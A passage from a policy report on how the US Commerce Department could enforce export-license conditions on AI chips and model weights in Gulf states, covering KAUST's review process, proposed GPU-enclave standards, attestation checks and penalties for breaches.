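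The main check on the GPU section appears to be a review of its proposed uses. KAUST has had a multidisciplinary committee to evaluate research proposals since 2009. Alvarez & Marsal, the security consultant that Commerce approved for the project, says the university extended this process to cover the license's rules on AI models, uses and data. The committee already knew the researchers, so it could take on the new checks without KAUST having to create a compliance office.

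The license itself is not public. Nor are the details of what KAUST monitors, what it reports to BIS and how often. Alvarez & Marsal does describe a general system for large sites:

- The operator keeps an inventory of hardware by serial number, from purchase to disposal.
- It approves users for particular projects instead of giving them general access.
- Software watches for unusual activity, and staff have to report serious problems to someone more senior.
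- An independent firm checks compliance continuously, and the operator sends reports that the government validates.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these the Shaheen license required. Neither KAUST's announcement nor Alvarez & Marsal's account says that the machine runs models in enclaves. The project shows that Commerce can impose detailed conditions and approve an outside firm to oversee them, but it did not test the Gulf scheme.

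It is also a small and unusual site. G42's 2025 license covered more than twelve times as many chips. A university can ask a researcher to explain a project before it starts, but a commercial service answering millions of requests a day cannot review each request that way.

Checking enclaves would be easier in one respect, because the inspector would check machines instead of people's intentions. Suppose a site has 12,500 servers. Over the past day, 12,470 have passed attestation, and another 26 are listed in the repair log. The inspector can focus on the remaining four, which might be broken, missing or running something else.

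This comparison works only if the inspector gets the attestation records directly from the key service, because an operator could edit its own copy. The comparison would miss a server that kept producing valid reports after tampering, as in the DDRop attack, so the inspector would also need physical checks.

### No standard for GPU enclaves

Inspectors would also need to know what counts as an adequate enclave, which US standards do not yet define. NIST's published reports on confidential computing cover only CPUs. In 2026, NIST released a draft on AI data centers, Special Publication 800-239, and took comments until September 25. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft describes confidential computing as an advance that can improve security while maintaining high performance.

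That recognition is useful, but an official could not turn the draft into a license condition. It analyzes threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations, and NIST describes it as groundwork for later guidelines. It also leaves the site's perimeter, building, staff and supply chain to a related project. The greatest danger to an enclave in the Gulf is someone opening the server, so a useful standard would have to cover the hardware and the building together.

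The NIST draft is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein notes that earlier NIST publications became binding when the government wrote them into contracts. If NIST finished a standard for GPU enclaves, Commerce could similarly write it into export licenses.

Until then, Commerce would have to write its own test. The table gives one possible version, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Wording that an inspector could test |
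|---|---|
| Models | Unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, including compressed or modified copies |
| Hardware | Listed CPUs and GPUs, minimum firmware versions, and encryption on every link between chips |
| Physical attack | A laboratory with $100,000 of equipment cannot extract a key or forge a report in 30 days |
| Attestation | Fresh reports from the CPU and every GPU, with proof that all of them are in the same registered server |
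| Software | The developer and an independent reviewer build identical copies of the loader |
| Keys | A key service in the United States, two people to approve any change to its rules, and permission that expires after 24 hours |
| New flaws | The key service rejects vulnerable software within 14 days of a fix |
| Inspection | Direct access to the key service's records, and entry to the site within 24 hours of a request |
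| Breach | A list of which failures stop key releases, and who decides |

The requirement to resist physical attack would be the hardest to meet. Researchers broke current Intel and AMD enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment, so servers that depend on those processors would fail it. Commerce could drop the requirement and approve existing hardware, but it should then say plainly that the condition does not protect model weights from a determined host.

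The first line would need regular revision, because training keeps getting more efficient. At the rate Egan cites, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with one eighth of the computation. A fixed threshold would miss this equally capable model. Commerce could add a capability test, such as whether a model can find serious software flaws on its own.

### Penalties for a breach

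The July 2026 rule weakened the penalties that depend on chip licenses. It did not affect those that depend on the model's developer.

| Penalty | Who can impose it? | Effect of the July 2026 rule in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing more chips | BIS | Much weaker against G42, government agencies and the eight American companies |
| Fines or prosecution for breaking license conditions | BIS and the Justice Department | Weaker, because the conditions on G42's chips appear to have lapsed |
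| Letting a site's keys expire | The developer | None |
| Withdrawing the model from a country | The developer, possibly on Commerce's orders | None |

BIS could still remove G42 from the approved list, but taking back a benefit is politically harder than refusing to grant one, especially when the recipient is a military partner. In Saudi Arabia, BIS can simply decline Humain's next application.

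Fines work better against companies than against governments. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment, the second largest civil penalty in the agency's history, according to Alvarez & Marsal. A fine that size would make an American cloud company careful about its staff and records, but a government that valued stolen weights at $1 billion could accept it.

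Letting keys expire is quicker and more precise. In June, Commerce's order against foreign users led Anthropic to shut down two models for everyone. A key-issuing service that identified each server could have stopped the Abu Dhabi site and left the others running. Commerce would still need the developer's cooperation or a legal order, because the developer would hold the keys.

Withdrawing the model from the whole country would put more pressure on the host government, but it would also punish hospitals and companies that had done nothing wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026) note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access in June without warning or any contractual remedy, and they recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access. A Gulf government could reasonably ask for such a guarantee before accepting American control of the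 keys, and the guarantee would need an exception for theft.

The two penalties that the July rule left intact would hurt a host least in the worst case, where it had already copied the weights, because it would no longer need the developer. The United States would then have to rely on refusing new chips, the threat it has weakened in the UAE, and on measures outside AI.
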